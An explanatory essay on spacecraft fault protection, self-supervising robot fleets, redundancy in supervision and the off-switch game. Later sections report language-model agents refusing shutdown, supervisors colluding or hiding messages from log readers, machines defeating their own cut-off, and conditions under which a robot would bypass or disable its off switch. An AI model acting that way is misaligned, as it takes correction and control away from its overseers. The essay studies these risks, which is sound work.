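Fault protection is the hardware, software and procedures that detect and respond to faults on a spacecraft. According to NASA's *Fault Protection* (1995), a design guide from JPL, it usually aims for a "safe, commandable state" that the craft can maintain for about two weeks. "Commandable" means that people can still send the craft instructions, so fault protection aims to preserve human access as well as the hardware.

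The craft handles a fault by itself only if controllers on Earth can't practically do so or if the fault needs action within two weeks. In every case, the controllers diagnose the fault and return the craft to normal operation.

The process starts with monitors, programs that compare a reading, such as a temperature or a voltage, with a limit. One bad reading usually doesn't trigger a response. A monitor may count consecutive out-of-range readings so that a brief glitch doesn't interrupt the mission. If one faulty sensor could set off a drastic response, NASA asks designers to require independent detections that agree.

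Once a monitor confirms a fault, it requests a response, a set of instructions that engineers wrote in advance. The response is meant to isolate the fault, for instance by switching from a failed radio to a spare. Each subsystem deals with its own faults if it can do so without disturbing the others, and the main computer handles the rest.

Safe mode is the general response to faults that people will need time to understand. The craft stops its planned work, switches off its instruments and other non-essential equipment, and turns to an angle that keeps it from overheating or freezing. It also restores two-way radio contact, typically through a low-gain antenna, whose wide beam can reach Earth without precise pointing but carries data slowly. If these aims conflict, the craft first protects its hardware, then its ability to receive commands, then its ability to send data.

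Morgan works through what Cassini would do if one of its three generators short-circuited:

1. The power system detects that the voltage has stayed too low for longer than a set time.
2. It isolates all three generators, switches off everything non-essential and steadies the voltage.
3. It turns the essential equipment back on, including the main computer, and records that the voltage dropped.
4. The main computer reads this record, reconnects the two healthy generators and puts the craft into safe mode.
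5. Controllers on Earth work out what happened and decide what to switch back on.

Making a spacecraft safe, like making a fenced robot cell safe, does not restart its work. NASA tells designers not to let a craft resume a cancelled programme by itself unless the work is critical, so recovery can be slow. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) reports that a fault put Deep Space 1, an experimental NASA probe, into safe mode on 6 May 1999 and that its team needed about a week to recover it completely.

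Designers make an exception for critical events such as entering orbit, when completing the manoeuvre takes priority over protecting the craft. A craft that shuts down at that moment may fly past the planet, just as a robotaxi that stops on an elevated road may be worse off than if it had kept going.

Designers also accept limits on fault protection to keep it simple. They only have to plan for one fault at a time, and NASA usually doesn't require protection against sabotage, design errors or mistaken commands from the craft's operators.

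### The command-loss timer

Safe mode is little use if the craft can no longer receive commands. The craft may not be able to detect this directly, because a failed receiver can look the same as a week in which Earth sends nothing. Many JPL spacecraft therefore have a command-loss timer, which counts down from a set value, usually several days, and restarts whenever a command arrives. If it reaches zero, the software treats the silence as a fault and tries other ways of receiving a signal.

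On Cassini, the software would first put the craft into safe mode, point the main antenna at the Sun and wait 15 hours. The Sun is much easier to find than Earth, and from Saturn the two always appear within a few degrees of each other. If no command arrived, the software would start swapping radio parts for their spares, waiting five to seven hours after each set of changes so that controllers could try the new arrangement. Eventually the craft would switch to the backup for its main computer and begin again. The first command to get through would end the search and leave the craft in the arrangement that worked.

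A spacecraft's command-loss response repeats until a command arrives, while its other fault responses eventually disable themselves so that a false alarm can't keep the craft in a loop. The command-loss response exists to put people back in control of a craft that no technician can reach. A watchdog timer on a warehouse cart only has to stop the cart, because a technician can walk over to it.

Fault protection can interfere with contact with Earth. In October 2024, it apparently switched off Voyager 1's main transmitter, NASA reported at the time. The probe changed to a much weaker transmitter, and engineers could not download data until they turned the main one back on the following month, according to NASA. When Voyager 1's power dropped unexpectedly in 2026, engineers switched off a science instrument before some components could shut themselves down, according to heise online's *NASA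 shuts down another instrument on the first Voyager probe to save power*.

### Voyager 2 turned away from Earth

On 21 July 2023, controllers sent Voyager 2 a planned series of commands that accidentally pointed its antenna 2 degrees away from Earth, according to JPL's *NASA Mission Update* (2023). The probe was 19.9 billion km away, so the error put the centre of its radio beam about 700 million km from Earth, more than four times Earth's distance from the Sun. Voyager 2 could no longer receive commands or return data.

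Engineers had programmed the probe to reset its orientation several times a year, and the next reset was due on 15 October, 86 days after the mistake. The resets were scheduled, so they did not depend on a monitor detecting a fault. That was useful here because nothing had broken and the probe had done what its operators told it to do.

By 1 August, the controllers had used several antennas to detect the probe's carrier signal, which was too faint to carry data but showed that the probe was still operating. Rather than wait until October, they had the Canberra station send a command strong enough to reach the misaligned antenna. The command, which JPL compared to a "shout", took 18.5 hours to arrive, and the controllers had to wait 37 hours after sending it to learn that it had worked. Data began to return on 4 August.

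People caused the loss of contact, and they restored it ten weeks before the automatic reset was due. The reset was still a valuable backup, because if the shout had failed, the mission would probably have lost only time.

Voyager 2's automatic fault protection can cut power use in an emergency, but the spacecraft also needs people to decide which science is worth keeping. Its generators lose about 4 watts a year. JPL's *NASA Engineers Help Prolong Voyager 2’s Science Mission* (2026) describes how engineers replaced some of the devices in use with lower-power alternatives, which should keep three instruments running for at least another year.

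### How NASA lost Mars Global Surveyor

NASA launched the orbiter Mars Global Surveyor in 1996 and lost contact with it in November 2006. NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), a preliminary report by an internal review board, traces the loss to an update more than a year earlier.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2005 | Controllers update the antenna angle for emergencies in two redundant control systems, but enter it with slightly different precision |
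| June 2006 | They try to correct the mismatch but write to the wrong memory addresses, which removes the limits on the solar panels' movement and corrupts the antenna angle |
| 2 November 2006 | A routine command drives a solar panel against its stop, and the fault protection treats the panel as stuck and puts the craft into an emergency mode |
| Soon after | The craft's new position exposes a battery to the Sun, and the software misreads the overheating as overcharging and stops charging it |
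| Within about 12 hours | The other battery cannot support the craft alone, and both run down |

At the last contact, the craft sent many alarms, but nothing in its data suggested immediate danger. Controllers found no signal at the next scheduled contact two hours later. Some radio science equipment had recorded faint transmissions in the hours after the fault, but nobody found the recording until the following week.

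The mistaken upload probably would not have destroyed Mars Global Surveyor without the faulty emergency response. Morgan lists a thermally safe position as a normal part of safe mode, but the spacecraft's response did not check for one, according to JPL's *Report Reveals Likely Causes of Mars Spacecraft Loss*.

The June upload had also corrupted the antenna angle, so the antenna pointed away from Earth when controllers needed to see the battery's temperature. This was a bigger problem than signal delay. Even when Mars is at its farthest, a question and its answer take about 44 minutes, so 12 hours would have allowed many exchanges. One mistake had both set off a dangerous automatic response and removed the human control layer that might have corrected it. The broken wire on the Kanazawa line had a similar double effect.

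The case is good evidence that human intervention can make a system less safe. The board called the original mismatch "numerically inconsequential", so the craft would apparently have been fine if nobody had corrected it. But people could not have left the craft alone for ten years, because the antenna angle needed occasional updates.

The board found that the team had followed its procedures, but that the procedures were inadequate to catch the errors. NASA had cut the budget and staff as it extended the mission, but the board found no direct evidence that the cuts caused the loss. It recommended closer review of unusual changes to stored data and a check of emergency modes for overheating. Both would help with a weakness that NASA's design guide allows, which is that fault protection may act on whatever its operators upload.

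### Remote Agent's timing fault

In May 1999, NASA gave software much more of the controllers' work when Remote Agent, an artificial intelligence program, operated parts of Deep Space 1 during two periods in one week.

Controllers usually send a spacecraft a detailed list of timed commands, but they gave Remote Agent goals, such as running the ion engine for at most 12 hours. A planner chose and scheduled the tasks needed to meet those goals. A second program, the executive, turned each task into commands. A third program diagnosed faults using a model of how each component behaves when working and when broken. It ruled out any combination of states that did not fit the sensor readings, so it could identify some faults that no sensor measured directly.

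JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) describes how the team tested Remote Agent with four simulated faults. When the camera seemed to be stuck on, the planner made a new plan that allowed for the extra power use. The software also restarted an electronics unit, recognised that a sensor had failed rather than the device it measured, and switched to other thrusters when one seemed to be stuck off.

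A real fault appeared about 20 hours into the experiment, when Remote Agent failed to turn the engine off. The executive had stopped issuing commands. Two of its threads, parts of a program that run at the same time, were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send.

The error depended on very precise timing. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues explain in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* how this kind of deadlock can arise. A thread checks whether anything new has happened, finds nothing and prepares to sleep until the next signal. If the signal comes after the check but before the thread is asleep, the thread misses it. If the thread that sent the signal is waiting for a reply, neither can continue. Programmers can prevent this by making the check and the sleep a single step that nothing can interrupt.

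The bug had never appeared in about 3,000 runs on Earth, but those runs were weak evidence of safety because none had included the order of events that triggered it. Two years before the flight, Havelund and colleagues had found an error of the same form in another part of the executive using a model checker, a program that explores every possible order of events in a simplified version of the software.

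The probe itself was healthy. Controllers retrieved diagnostic data and halted the experiment at 4:10 p.m., about nine hours after they noticed the problem, according to Energy Daily's *HAL Gets A Bug In Deep Space*. JPL's press release credits Remote Agent with providing the clues that explained the bug. Bernard and colleagues give people a larger role, reporting that the team used low-level commands to gather information and then identified the flaw in the code.

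The team wrote a correction and a new six-hour test overnight. Project managers approved the test but refused to send the correction, because the team had not tested it enough and the bug was unlikely to recur so soon. Remote Agent ran again on 21 May with the bug still in place. A lost message then caused it to misjudge the engine's state, but this did no harm, and the experiment met its remaining objectives.

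Remote Agent could repair or work around faults in equipment that its models covered. It could not work around the deadlock in the same way, because the executive had to carry out any repair. Remote Agent's designers had provided a single command to disable the whole experiment, which either controllers or the probe's ordinary fault protection could issue without relying on Remote Agent.

### What Mars rovers decided by 2026

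Perseverance can find its own path around obstacles to a destination that people have set. Its range used to depend on how well it could track its position, which it estimated from pictures of the ground as it drove. The errors could add up to 35 metres on a long drive. If this uncertainty meant that it could be too close to possible hazards, it might stop and wait for people to locate it, which could take a day or more.

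Since February 2026, the rover has been able to locate itself to within about 25 centimetres by comparing its pictures with maps made from orbit, a calculation that takes about two minutes. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026), controllers can now send it "potentially unlimited distances" without further contact. The calculation runs several times on a fast commercial processor, and one of the rover's main computers checks that the answers match. In testing, the team found repeated errors of a millimetre and traced them to about 25 damaged bits of memory.

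JPL has also tried giving some of the route planning to AI. Human planners normally choose waypoints, the fixed positions where a rover takes up new instructions. For two drives in December 2025, Claude, a family of AI models from Anthropic, chose the waypoints from orbital images and data on the slope of the ground. Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows that rover planners can also review afterwards why the rover took one path over another.

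For these drives, people no longer planned the route, but they still checked the commands before sending them to the rover. The check causes little delay for a rover that gets instructions about once a day, but a robotaxi waiting for approval at an intersection where the traffic lights are out may block traffic.

### Limits of the comparison with ground robots

A stranded spacecraft rarely endangers anyone. NASA lost a valuable orbiter when Mars Global Surveyor failed, but nobody was near enough to be hurt. If harm means only injury to people, as in ISO's draft standard for machinery, the loss was not a safety failure.

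Fault protection is therefore designed to save the mission, rather than to protect people as a safety system in a factory or a car does. Its designers knowingly risk the craft to complete a critical event. The share of missions that survive is weak evidence of how often a similar design would injure people on Earth. Crewed spacecraft, and satellites that might hit something or fall on inhabited land, are closer comparisons than Voyager 2 or the Mars missions.

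A probe between planets can often wait two weeks for help because little around it changes, while a robotaxi on a ring road may need help in less than two minutes. But ground robots are much easier to repair. A technician can drive to a stopped truck and replace the broken part, whereas spacecraft carry spare radios and computers because nobody can bring them new ones.

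## Robot communities that would supervise themselves

A spacecraft's fault protection keeps it safe until people on Earth can take over. A group of robots might also be able to do what those people do, by inspecting, repairing and redirecting one another. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), from a ten-week summer study in 1980, describes an early and very ambitious version of this idea, a factory on the Moon that would repair and copy itself.

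### NASA's self-copying lunar factory

The study team wanted to keep people off the Moon because workers there would be expensive and in danger. An ordinary automated factory would eventually wear out or use up the ore around it, and a crew would then have to go and build another. A factory that could build its own successor would not need that crew.

The team's design starts with a 100-ton "seed", which robots unpack over a year into a disc 120 metres across. It has eight parts:

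- radio beacons that let the mobile robots work out where they are
- paving robots that melt lunar soil into basalt slabs for the floor
- mining robots that dig soil from a pit around the disc
- a chemical plant that extracts useful materials from the soil
- a fabrication shop that turns the materials into parts
- an assembly shop that turns the parts into machines
- a roof of solar cells
- a central computer

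Repairs go through the assembly shop. Robots there join parts into larger units and check that each unit is sound and works. The units then go into a store or straight to mobile repair robots, which carry them to the machine that needs them. The central computer schedules the inspections and repairs, and passes orders down to smaller computers in each part of the factory. In principle, the factory could also replace the repair robots.

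The factory probably could not make everything it needed. Earlier studies of space manufacturing had estimated that a plant could supply 90% to 96% of its own materials. The rest would be "vitamin parts" from Earth, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. A factory would have to process 10 to 1,000 times as much soil to make the last few per cent itself. In the team's growth table, one factory becomes 512 after ten working years. If all 512 then built another copy, they would need roughly 2,000 to 5,000 tons of parts from Earth that year. People could therefore halt the growth, and eventually the repairs, by not sending any chips.

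The team called its numbers "only crude estimates", and the lunar factory is still a proposal. *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration*, a 2024 conference abstract, suggests launching a 10-tonne unit that would grow to 100 tonnes before copying itself.

### What the team left to people

NASA's team planned a lunar factory with no workers on the Moon, but it kept a human control layer. People on Earth could reprogram the factory and redesign later copies as their needs changed. In a second version, a construction machine commands its own plant and each new copy until the copy can command itself, but these functions "can be overridden at any time by external means". The team also considered less independent arrangements, such as having a computer on the Moon handle routine work under human supervisors or having workers on Earth operate the machines directly.

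The team proposed two ways to control the number of factories. Each factory's instructions would limit how many copies it made, and controllers on Earth could send a signal that cut the main power to one factory, a group or all of them. The team thought shutting factories down would be fairly easy because each distributes its electricity from a central source, whereas every cell of an animal produces its own energy. It was less confident about much smaller self-copying machines, which might be almost impossible to control once there were enough of them.

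The team also worried that a machine might learn to defeat its own cut-off. It concluded that a machine would probably need four abilities to do this: forming new concepts, inspecting itself, writing its own programs and rebuilding its own parts. The team did not establish whether these four would be enough.

A machine needs the same abilities to inspect and rebuild itself in order to make its own repairs, so giving robots all the repair work makes it harder to be sure that the cut-off will keep working. Today's factory robots are far from repairing themselves. A technician fits their spare parts, and no arm in a fenced cell can rewire its own stop circuit.

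### Recovery in four steps

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Single-Agent Robotics*, propose a much more modest system, in which a mixed fleet of robots deals with most of its own failures. Each robot keeps its own rules and its own authority to recover from faults. A shared register lists what each robot can do for the others, such as opening a secure door. Robots can ask each other for help but cannot command it. When one needs the door open, it sends a request, and the robot that can open the door checks the request against its own rules before accepting.

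When something goes wrong, the fleet works through four levels of recovery:

1. The robot tries to solve the problem itself, within a limit on time and attempts.
2. It requests help from another robot.
3. The fleet software gives the task to a different robot, which continues from a defined checkpoint.
4. The software calls a human supervisor.

In one test, a heavy-transport robot's gripper weakened while the robot was carrying a load. The robot used up its two retries in 30 seconds. No other robot could help, and the fleet software could not reassign the task, so the problem went to a person.

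People also handle matters that are not failures. The software can flag a request for human review if the robots' rules do not clearly allow or forbid it. In another test, two robots requested the same carrier at once, and the human supervisor gave it to the one with the more urgent delivery. The design automates much of the routine recovery work but leaves hard choices about priorities to people.

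### How well it worked in simulation

Qin and colleagues compared their design with two alternatives in a simulated fleet of four robots. In one alternative, a central controller made all the decisions. In the other, each robot had four separate software agents, for planning, execution, communication and recovery. The team ran each design 100 times across five scenarios.

| Result | Federated robots | Central controller | Four agents per robot |
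|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 93% | 94% | 84% |
| Failures resolved by the robot itself or another robot | 89% | 51% | 80% |
| Runs that called in a human supervisor | 14% | 32% | 19% |
| Average time to reassign a task or escalate | 3.0 seconds | 2.1 seconds | 5.2 seconds |

The federated fleet needed people less than half as often as the centrally controlled one and completed about as many tasks. The gap between 14% and 19% could easily be due to chance. With 16 robots, the federated fleet still completed 88% of its tasks, against 81% for the central controller.

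These results are weak evidence about real fleets. The simulation covered messages and decisions but not physical movement or sensor noise, and no message got lost. Qin and colleagues built both alternatives themselves, which they consider the study's most important limitation.

One of their measures also gave an odd result. When they removed the recovery layers, so that every failure went straight to a person, the share of failures supposedly resolved by robots rose from 90% to 97%. It should have fallen, so the 89% in the table may be unreliable. The share of tasks completed did fall in that test, from 95% to 74%, which suggests that the layers were useful.

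Removing the shared register reduced completed tasks even more, to 46%. Without the register, each robot can keep working alone but cannot find help. A fault in the register could therefore affect the whole fleet at once.

The larger gap in the evidence concerns fault detection, which has to happen before recovery can begin. The team simulated weak grippers, slow messages and breaches of the robots' trust settings, but not a robot that wrongly reported it was healthy. Catching that error takes a separate supervisor, which helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the robot.

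### Why a second copy helps less than it seems

Suppose two machine supervisors monitor the same robot, and each misses one fault in 1,000. If their failures are independent, the chance that both miss a given fault is

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or one in a million. A third supervisor would make it one in a billion. By comparison, a person who misses one fault in ten looks useless.

But two copies of a program usually have the same blind spots. Reliability engineers often allow for this with the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fraction β of each supervisor's failures comes from a cause that disables every copy at once. If p is the chance that one supervisor misses a fault, then

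chance that both miss it = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Here βp is the chance of a shared failure, and the rest is the chance that both supervisors fail separately at the same time. If β is 10%, the chance of a shared failure is 0.0001 and the chance of two separate failures is 0.00000081. Together, the two supervisors miss about one fault in 9,900, roughly 100 times the rate of one in a million.

| Supervisors | If all failures are independent | If copies share 10% of failures |
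|---|---|---|
| One machine | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two copies | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 9,900 |
| Three copies | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two copies and an independent person who misses one fault in ten | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 99,000 |

A third copy of the machine barely helps because it doesn't reduce the shared failures. Adding the person instead cuts the number of missed faults to a tenth, even though the person misses 100 times as many faults as either machine. Even one machine and the person would together miss one fault in 10,000, the same as three copies of the machine.

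The 10% figure is an assumption that is hard to check. If two copies share 10% of their failures, engineers would have to test about 30,000 faults for a 95% chance of seeing both miss the same one. The tests would also include only faults that somebody had thought of. Remote Agent's timing bug went undetected in tests on Earth in much the same way.

The calculation also leaves out the harm a supervisor can do by intervening. Suppose a plant has 100 faults a year and every missed fault causes an accident. Two copies would let through about one accident every 99 years, and adding the person would prevent about one every 110 years. But if the person's own mistakes caused one equally bad accident per century, the plant would be slightly safer without them. Staff at Andover switched off the sprinklers during a fire, so this is a real possibility, especially where the automation is already very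 good.

### Where independence comes from

A person is independent of the machines only if they have another way of finding out what is happening. The engineer at Andover saw the fire directly, after the air-sampling system had missed it. The dispatchers on the Kanazawa line had no other way to find out, and no alarm came up before the train left in the wrong direction. A supervisor who waits for an alarm will miss every fault that the alarm misses, so adding that supervisor to the two machines would not improve detection.

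The tenfold improvement also requires the person to catch nine out of ten of the faults that both machines missed. Those faults are likely to be harder to catch than average. If the person catches only half of them, the improvement is twofold.

The independent supervisor in the calculation does not have to be human. A machine that missed one fault in ten, for reasons unrelated to the others' failures, would bring the same tenfold improvement, and it could be very crude. For example, a cheap heat sensor above a robot charger may be a better backup for a smoke detector than a second smoke detector of the same model, because heat can reach the sensor even when smoke reaches neither detector.

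Two machines from different companies can still fail together. At Kanazawa, the motor controllers and the detector for backward movement came from different makers, but both failed because of one broken wire. Two supervisors can also share a power supply, a map, a clock or a software update. If both learned from the same data, they may misclassify the same unusual object. Engineers can trace shared wires and power supplies with enough effort, but shared assumptions are harder to find, since even separate teams may work from the same specification and leave out the same hazard.

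A differently built machine can therefore replace a person for faults that designers can define, such as overheating, excessive speed or movement in the wrong direction. For many of these, it will do better because it reacts faster and never gets bored. It is much harder to build a machine that detects problems the specification left out.

### What more supervisors cannot catch

Supervisors check a robot against an objective, so they can't help if the objective is wrong. NASA's team gives the example of a literal-minded bulldozer driver who obeys an order to drive into a parking lot even if the lot is full of cars. Any number of supervisors that checked only whether the bulldozer had reached the lot would all report success.

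An unforeseen hazard can also pass every check. The team warned that if each lunar factory leaked a little gas, millions of them could create enough of an atmosphere to disrupt equipment that needs a vacuum. Each factory's monitors could show a normal leak while the total became dangerous. People could easily overlook this too, as the engineers at Kanazawa overlooked the broken-wire problem. But once people understand the damage, they can set a new limit or build fewer factories, which a monitor with a fixed list of limits cannot do.

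In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) argues that owners could delegate even the big-picture monitoring of an automated business to machines, and that running without any human oversight may become common in some fields. He also explains that no company has yet taken all discretion away from its managers because rules cover only the changes that somebody foresaw. A manager with orders to buy materials at a fixed price misses the chance to pay less when the market falls. A manager with orders to buy at the lowest price may have to use a supplier that sells poor materials or is in trouble with its workers.

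The same problem arises with public infrastructure. Suppose robots run a port as cheaply as possible, and after an earthquake the city needs the berths for relief ships. The cranes work and the trucks keep a safe distance, so no supervisor has a fault to report. Adding an independent person would not help if they only looked for faults. Somebody needs the authority to give the port a different task, and the robots need a way to receive that task.

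### When machine supervisors interact

Software supervisors that interact can also fail as a group. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divide such failures into three types. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to cooperate. In conflict, they fail to cooperate because their goals differ. In collusion, they cooperate when people don't want them to, as when pricing programs that should compete keep prices high together.

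The simulation by Qin and colleagues provides some evidence of miscoordination. In one scenario, two tasks needed the same door-opening robot, and the central controller assigned it to both at once in 85% of runs. When each robot contained four agents, the agents negotiated separately and had an average of 2.4 authority conflicts per run. In another scenario, these agents got stuck in a loop in 23% of runs because it was unclear which of them was responsible for recovery. The federated robots had no authority conflicts in the door scenario, so clear rules about who decides may prevent much of this miscoordination.

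Conflict is more likely when robots have different owners. A port's software may order trucks off the quay to make room for the next ship, while the haulage company's software keeps them there until they have full loads. Both systems would be working correctly, but they could not resolve the conflict without a rule that both owners had accepted.

NASA's team speculated, by analogy with evolutionary biology, about a harsher kind of conflict between machines on the Moon. Machines would need some way to tell whether another machine was endangering the factory, and they might judge by resemblance, repairing machines like themselves and dismantling those that were different. The team expected machines that did this to outnumber the others over several generations, and thought some machines might come to imitate the signs of kinship to get repairs and energy. If this happened, it would be bad for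 supervision, because the community would dismantle the differently built machines it needed to catch its shared faults.

Collusion would undermine supervision most directly, since a supervisor is useful only if it reports what it finds. If an owner rewards both a robot and its supervisor for keeping a production line running, and both programs learn from experience, they may settle into a pattern in which the supervisor lets minor faults pass and the line never stops, without either program planning to deceive anyone. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion between AI agents in markets, cites a warning by Bisconti and colleagues that collusion can arise "even at the oversight layer" while each agent complies with its own local rules. It also notes that agents can coordinate through messages hidden in ordinary-looking content, which a person reading the logs could miss.

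It is unclear how much this matters for robots in 2026. Hammond and colleagues present case studies that include coordination failures in driving, falsehoods that spread through networks of AI agents, and unprompted attacks on agents that oversee others. But they say groups of advanced agents are still relatively rare, and they consider automated warehouses controlled enough to avoid the most severe risks. A warehouse robot that can only report its position and accept a route can do little to collude. The danger is greater when supervisors can write to one another freely and choose how to carry out a task. Two supervisors that can influence each other's reports are not independent, even if their sensors and hardware are different.

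## The off-switch game and robots that can weigh a shutdown command

Supervision is of little use if the supervisor can't stop the robot. A conventional emergency stop doesn't depend on the robot accepting the command. The red button beside a welding cell works without the program that plans the welds, so nothing that program predicts about being stopped can affect the button.

A robot that plans its own actions could try to prevent a shutdown if the stop command has to go through its planner. Suppose a warehouse robot has the objective of delivering as many boxes as possible, and can predict what happens after someone presses its stop button. A stopped robot delivers nothing, so a plan that keeps people away from the button scores higher than one that doesn't. The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes the problem as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An objective and a model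 of the world that includes the button are enough to produce this behavior, even without an instinct for survival.

Industrial robots in 2026 probably don't plan like this, but some software comes closer. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond note in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (2026) that researchers have observed language-model agents refusing to shut down so they could complete a goal, despite explicit instructions to the contrary.

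### How the game works

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a robot would gain by leaving its off switch alone. In their model, the robot is considering one action, whose value to a person is U. The robot doesn't know U, only how likely its possible values are. It moves first and has three choices:

- act at once, which is worth U
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
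- propose the action and wait, after which the person either allows it (worth U) or switches the robot off (worth 0)

A person who knows U and chooses well will allow the action if U is positive and stop it if U is negative. Waiting is then worth

E[max(U, 0)]

where E means the average over all possible values, weighted by their probabilities. Without the person, the robot has to make one choice for every case, so the best it can achieve is max(E[U], 0). Waiting is never worth less than that, because the person picks the better option in each case separately. It is worth strictly more whenever U could turn out either positive or negative.

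The robot in this game aims to produce value for the person. It has no rule requiring it to obey, but it treats a press of the switch as evidence that the action was bad. A lightning strike would also stop the robot but would give it no information about U, so the robot would have good reason to avoid lightning.

### A worked example

Suppose a robot in a chemical plant proposes to open a valve. With probability 0.9, this is useful and worth +10. With probability 0.1, a technician is working on the pipe, and opening the valve is worth −50.

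Acting at once: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4

Waiting for a perfect decision: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

Without a person to check with, the robot would open the valve, because the expected value of opening it is 4 and the value of not opening it is 0. Waiting for the person's decision raises the expected value by 5, entirely because the person stops the robot in one case out of ten.

Now suppose the person decides wrongly with probability e, whether or not the technician is there. Waiting is worth

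0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.1 × (−50) × e = 9 − 14e

Waiting beats acting as long as e is below 5/14, or about 0.36. If the person decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth only 2, and the robot would do better by acting on its own.

Waiting also takes time. If the delay reduces the payoff by c, waiting is worth 9 − 14e − c, and e must be below (5 − c)/14 for waiting to be better than acting.

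| Cost of delay | Error rate below which waiting is better |
|---|---|
| 0 | 36% |
| 1 | 29% |
| 2 | 21% |
| 4 | 7% |
| 5 | None |

When remote staff have too many requests, as in the San Francisco blackout, delay becomes more harmful for every robot at once. *The Oversight Game* (2025) treats how to use limited human attention as a separate problem from working out what people want.

If the person approves everything without looking, waiting is worth 4, the same as acting, so an inattentive supervisor neither helps nor harms. The robot does better alone only when the person stops too many harmless actions. Even a person who always caught the dangerous case would do more harm than good if they stopped more than about 56% of the harmless actions.

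However, the 36% threshold is based on average value rather than safety. At an error rate of 40%, acting is worth 4 and waiting 3.4, so the robot in the model would act. It would then open the valve on the technician in 10% of cases, compared with 4% if it waited. An operator who puts safety ahead of output would want the robot to wait.

### What the result assumes

The theorem assumes that the robot is uncertain about what people want, treats the person's choice as evidence about it, and has a sound model of how that person decides.

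Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot certain of its objective has reason to wait only for a person who never errs. If the robot is sure that U is 10, waiting is worth 10 × (1 − e), which is less than 10 if the person ever makes a mistake. A robot that treats the switch as a random event has no reason to wait. If the switch stops half of all actions at random, waiting in the valve example is worth half of 4, or 2.

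The robot's model of the person matters because people vary. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) proves more generally that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person giving the orders is perfectly rational.

Agrawal and colleagues derive an exact threshold for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The person makes most of their mistakes when the stakes are small, and β measures how error-prone they are. The robot does at least as well by waiting as long as

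|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

If σ and β are both 1, the robot waits when its estimate of U is within 0.5 of zero. If it learns enough to halve σ, it waits only when the estimate is within 0.125 of zero. So as the robot learns more, it becomes less willing to wait, unless the person's decisions improve too. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes bell curves and this pattern of mistakes as unrealistic in most cases, and extends the analysis to any beliefs and any kind of human error.

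Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that uncertainty beyond what the evidence justifies makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

The original game also lasts only one round. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, extends it to 100 rounds. The robot proposes an action worth −1, and the person tells it to shut down. But another action is worth +1, so the robot gains by staying on and proposing that one in the next round. A person whose only control is an off switch has to use it both to reject an action and to end the robot's work, and the robot can't tell which they mean. The problem goes away if the person can also reply "wait", which rejects the action but lets the robot keep working.

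The result depends on two further conditions. First, the person must be the robot's only source of information about U, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. Second, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the result applies only to a robot already trying to produce what the person values, which nobody yet knows how to ensure. The game doesn't describe a robot rewarded for boxes per hour.

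### When the person knows less than the robot

Even a perfectly rational person may lack information that the robot has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a software assistant with code for deleting files. The person knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows whether the code is written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

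| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a person with version 1.0 should refuse, because running the code yields −1 on average, and a person with version 2.0 should agree, because it yields +2. Always asking therefore yields an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, since the four outcomes are then +3, −1, 0 and +5. The best arrangement bypasses the person half the time, even though both sides want the same thing and neither makes a mistake.

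Giving the person more information doesn't always help. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant asks less often when the person knows exactly which version she has. Because it asks about only one type of code, asking tells her which type it has found, and knowing her version lets her make better use of that hint. But Garber and colleagues find that the assistant can always defer if the person knows everything it knows, or if it can pass on everything it has observed.

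Robots and their remote staff seldom meet that condition. A car's sensors measure distances that a remote agent can't judge from video, while the agent may know why the street is full of fire engines. *Human Control* (2023) sets out conditions under which a robot that learns people's preferences will shut down when it should. Two of these conditions are that the robot knows what the person has observed and that nobody requests a shutdown unnecessarily. A warehouse robot can't rely on either condition when a passing worker presses its stop button.

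Robots that would each defer to a human when alone may also stop deferring when in a group. In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, two programs each control an advertising campaign under one manager. Each estimates that its own campaign will do good and the other's will do harm. If one program were switched off, the other would request the manager's approval before launching. When both are running, each launches without requesting approval, because the manager, if given the choice, might run only the other campaign.

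This doesn't happen if the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values. That might be true for two robots in different buildings, but it's unlikely to be true for two that share a narrow aisle. A company that tests each robot's response to a stop command separately could therefore miss a problem that appears only in the fleet.

### A robot that is certain of the wrong objective

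Programmers also make mistakes when they write a robot's objective. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a robot that has a 10% chance of a sign error in its objective, which makes a harmful action look valuable. The action causes harm in half of the faulty cases, or 5% overall, with a loss of 50 each time. This lowers the average result by 2.5, which is more than the robot's maximum possible result of 2.

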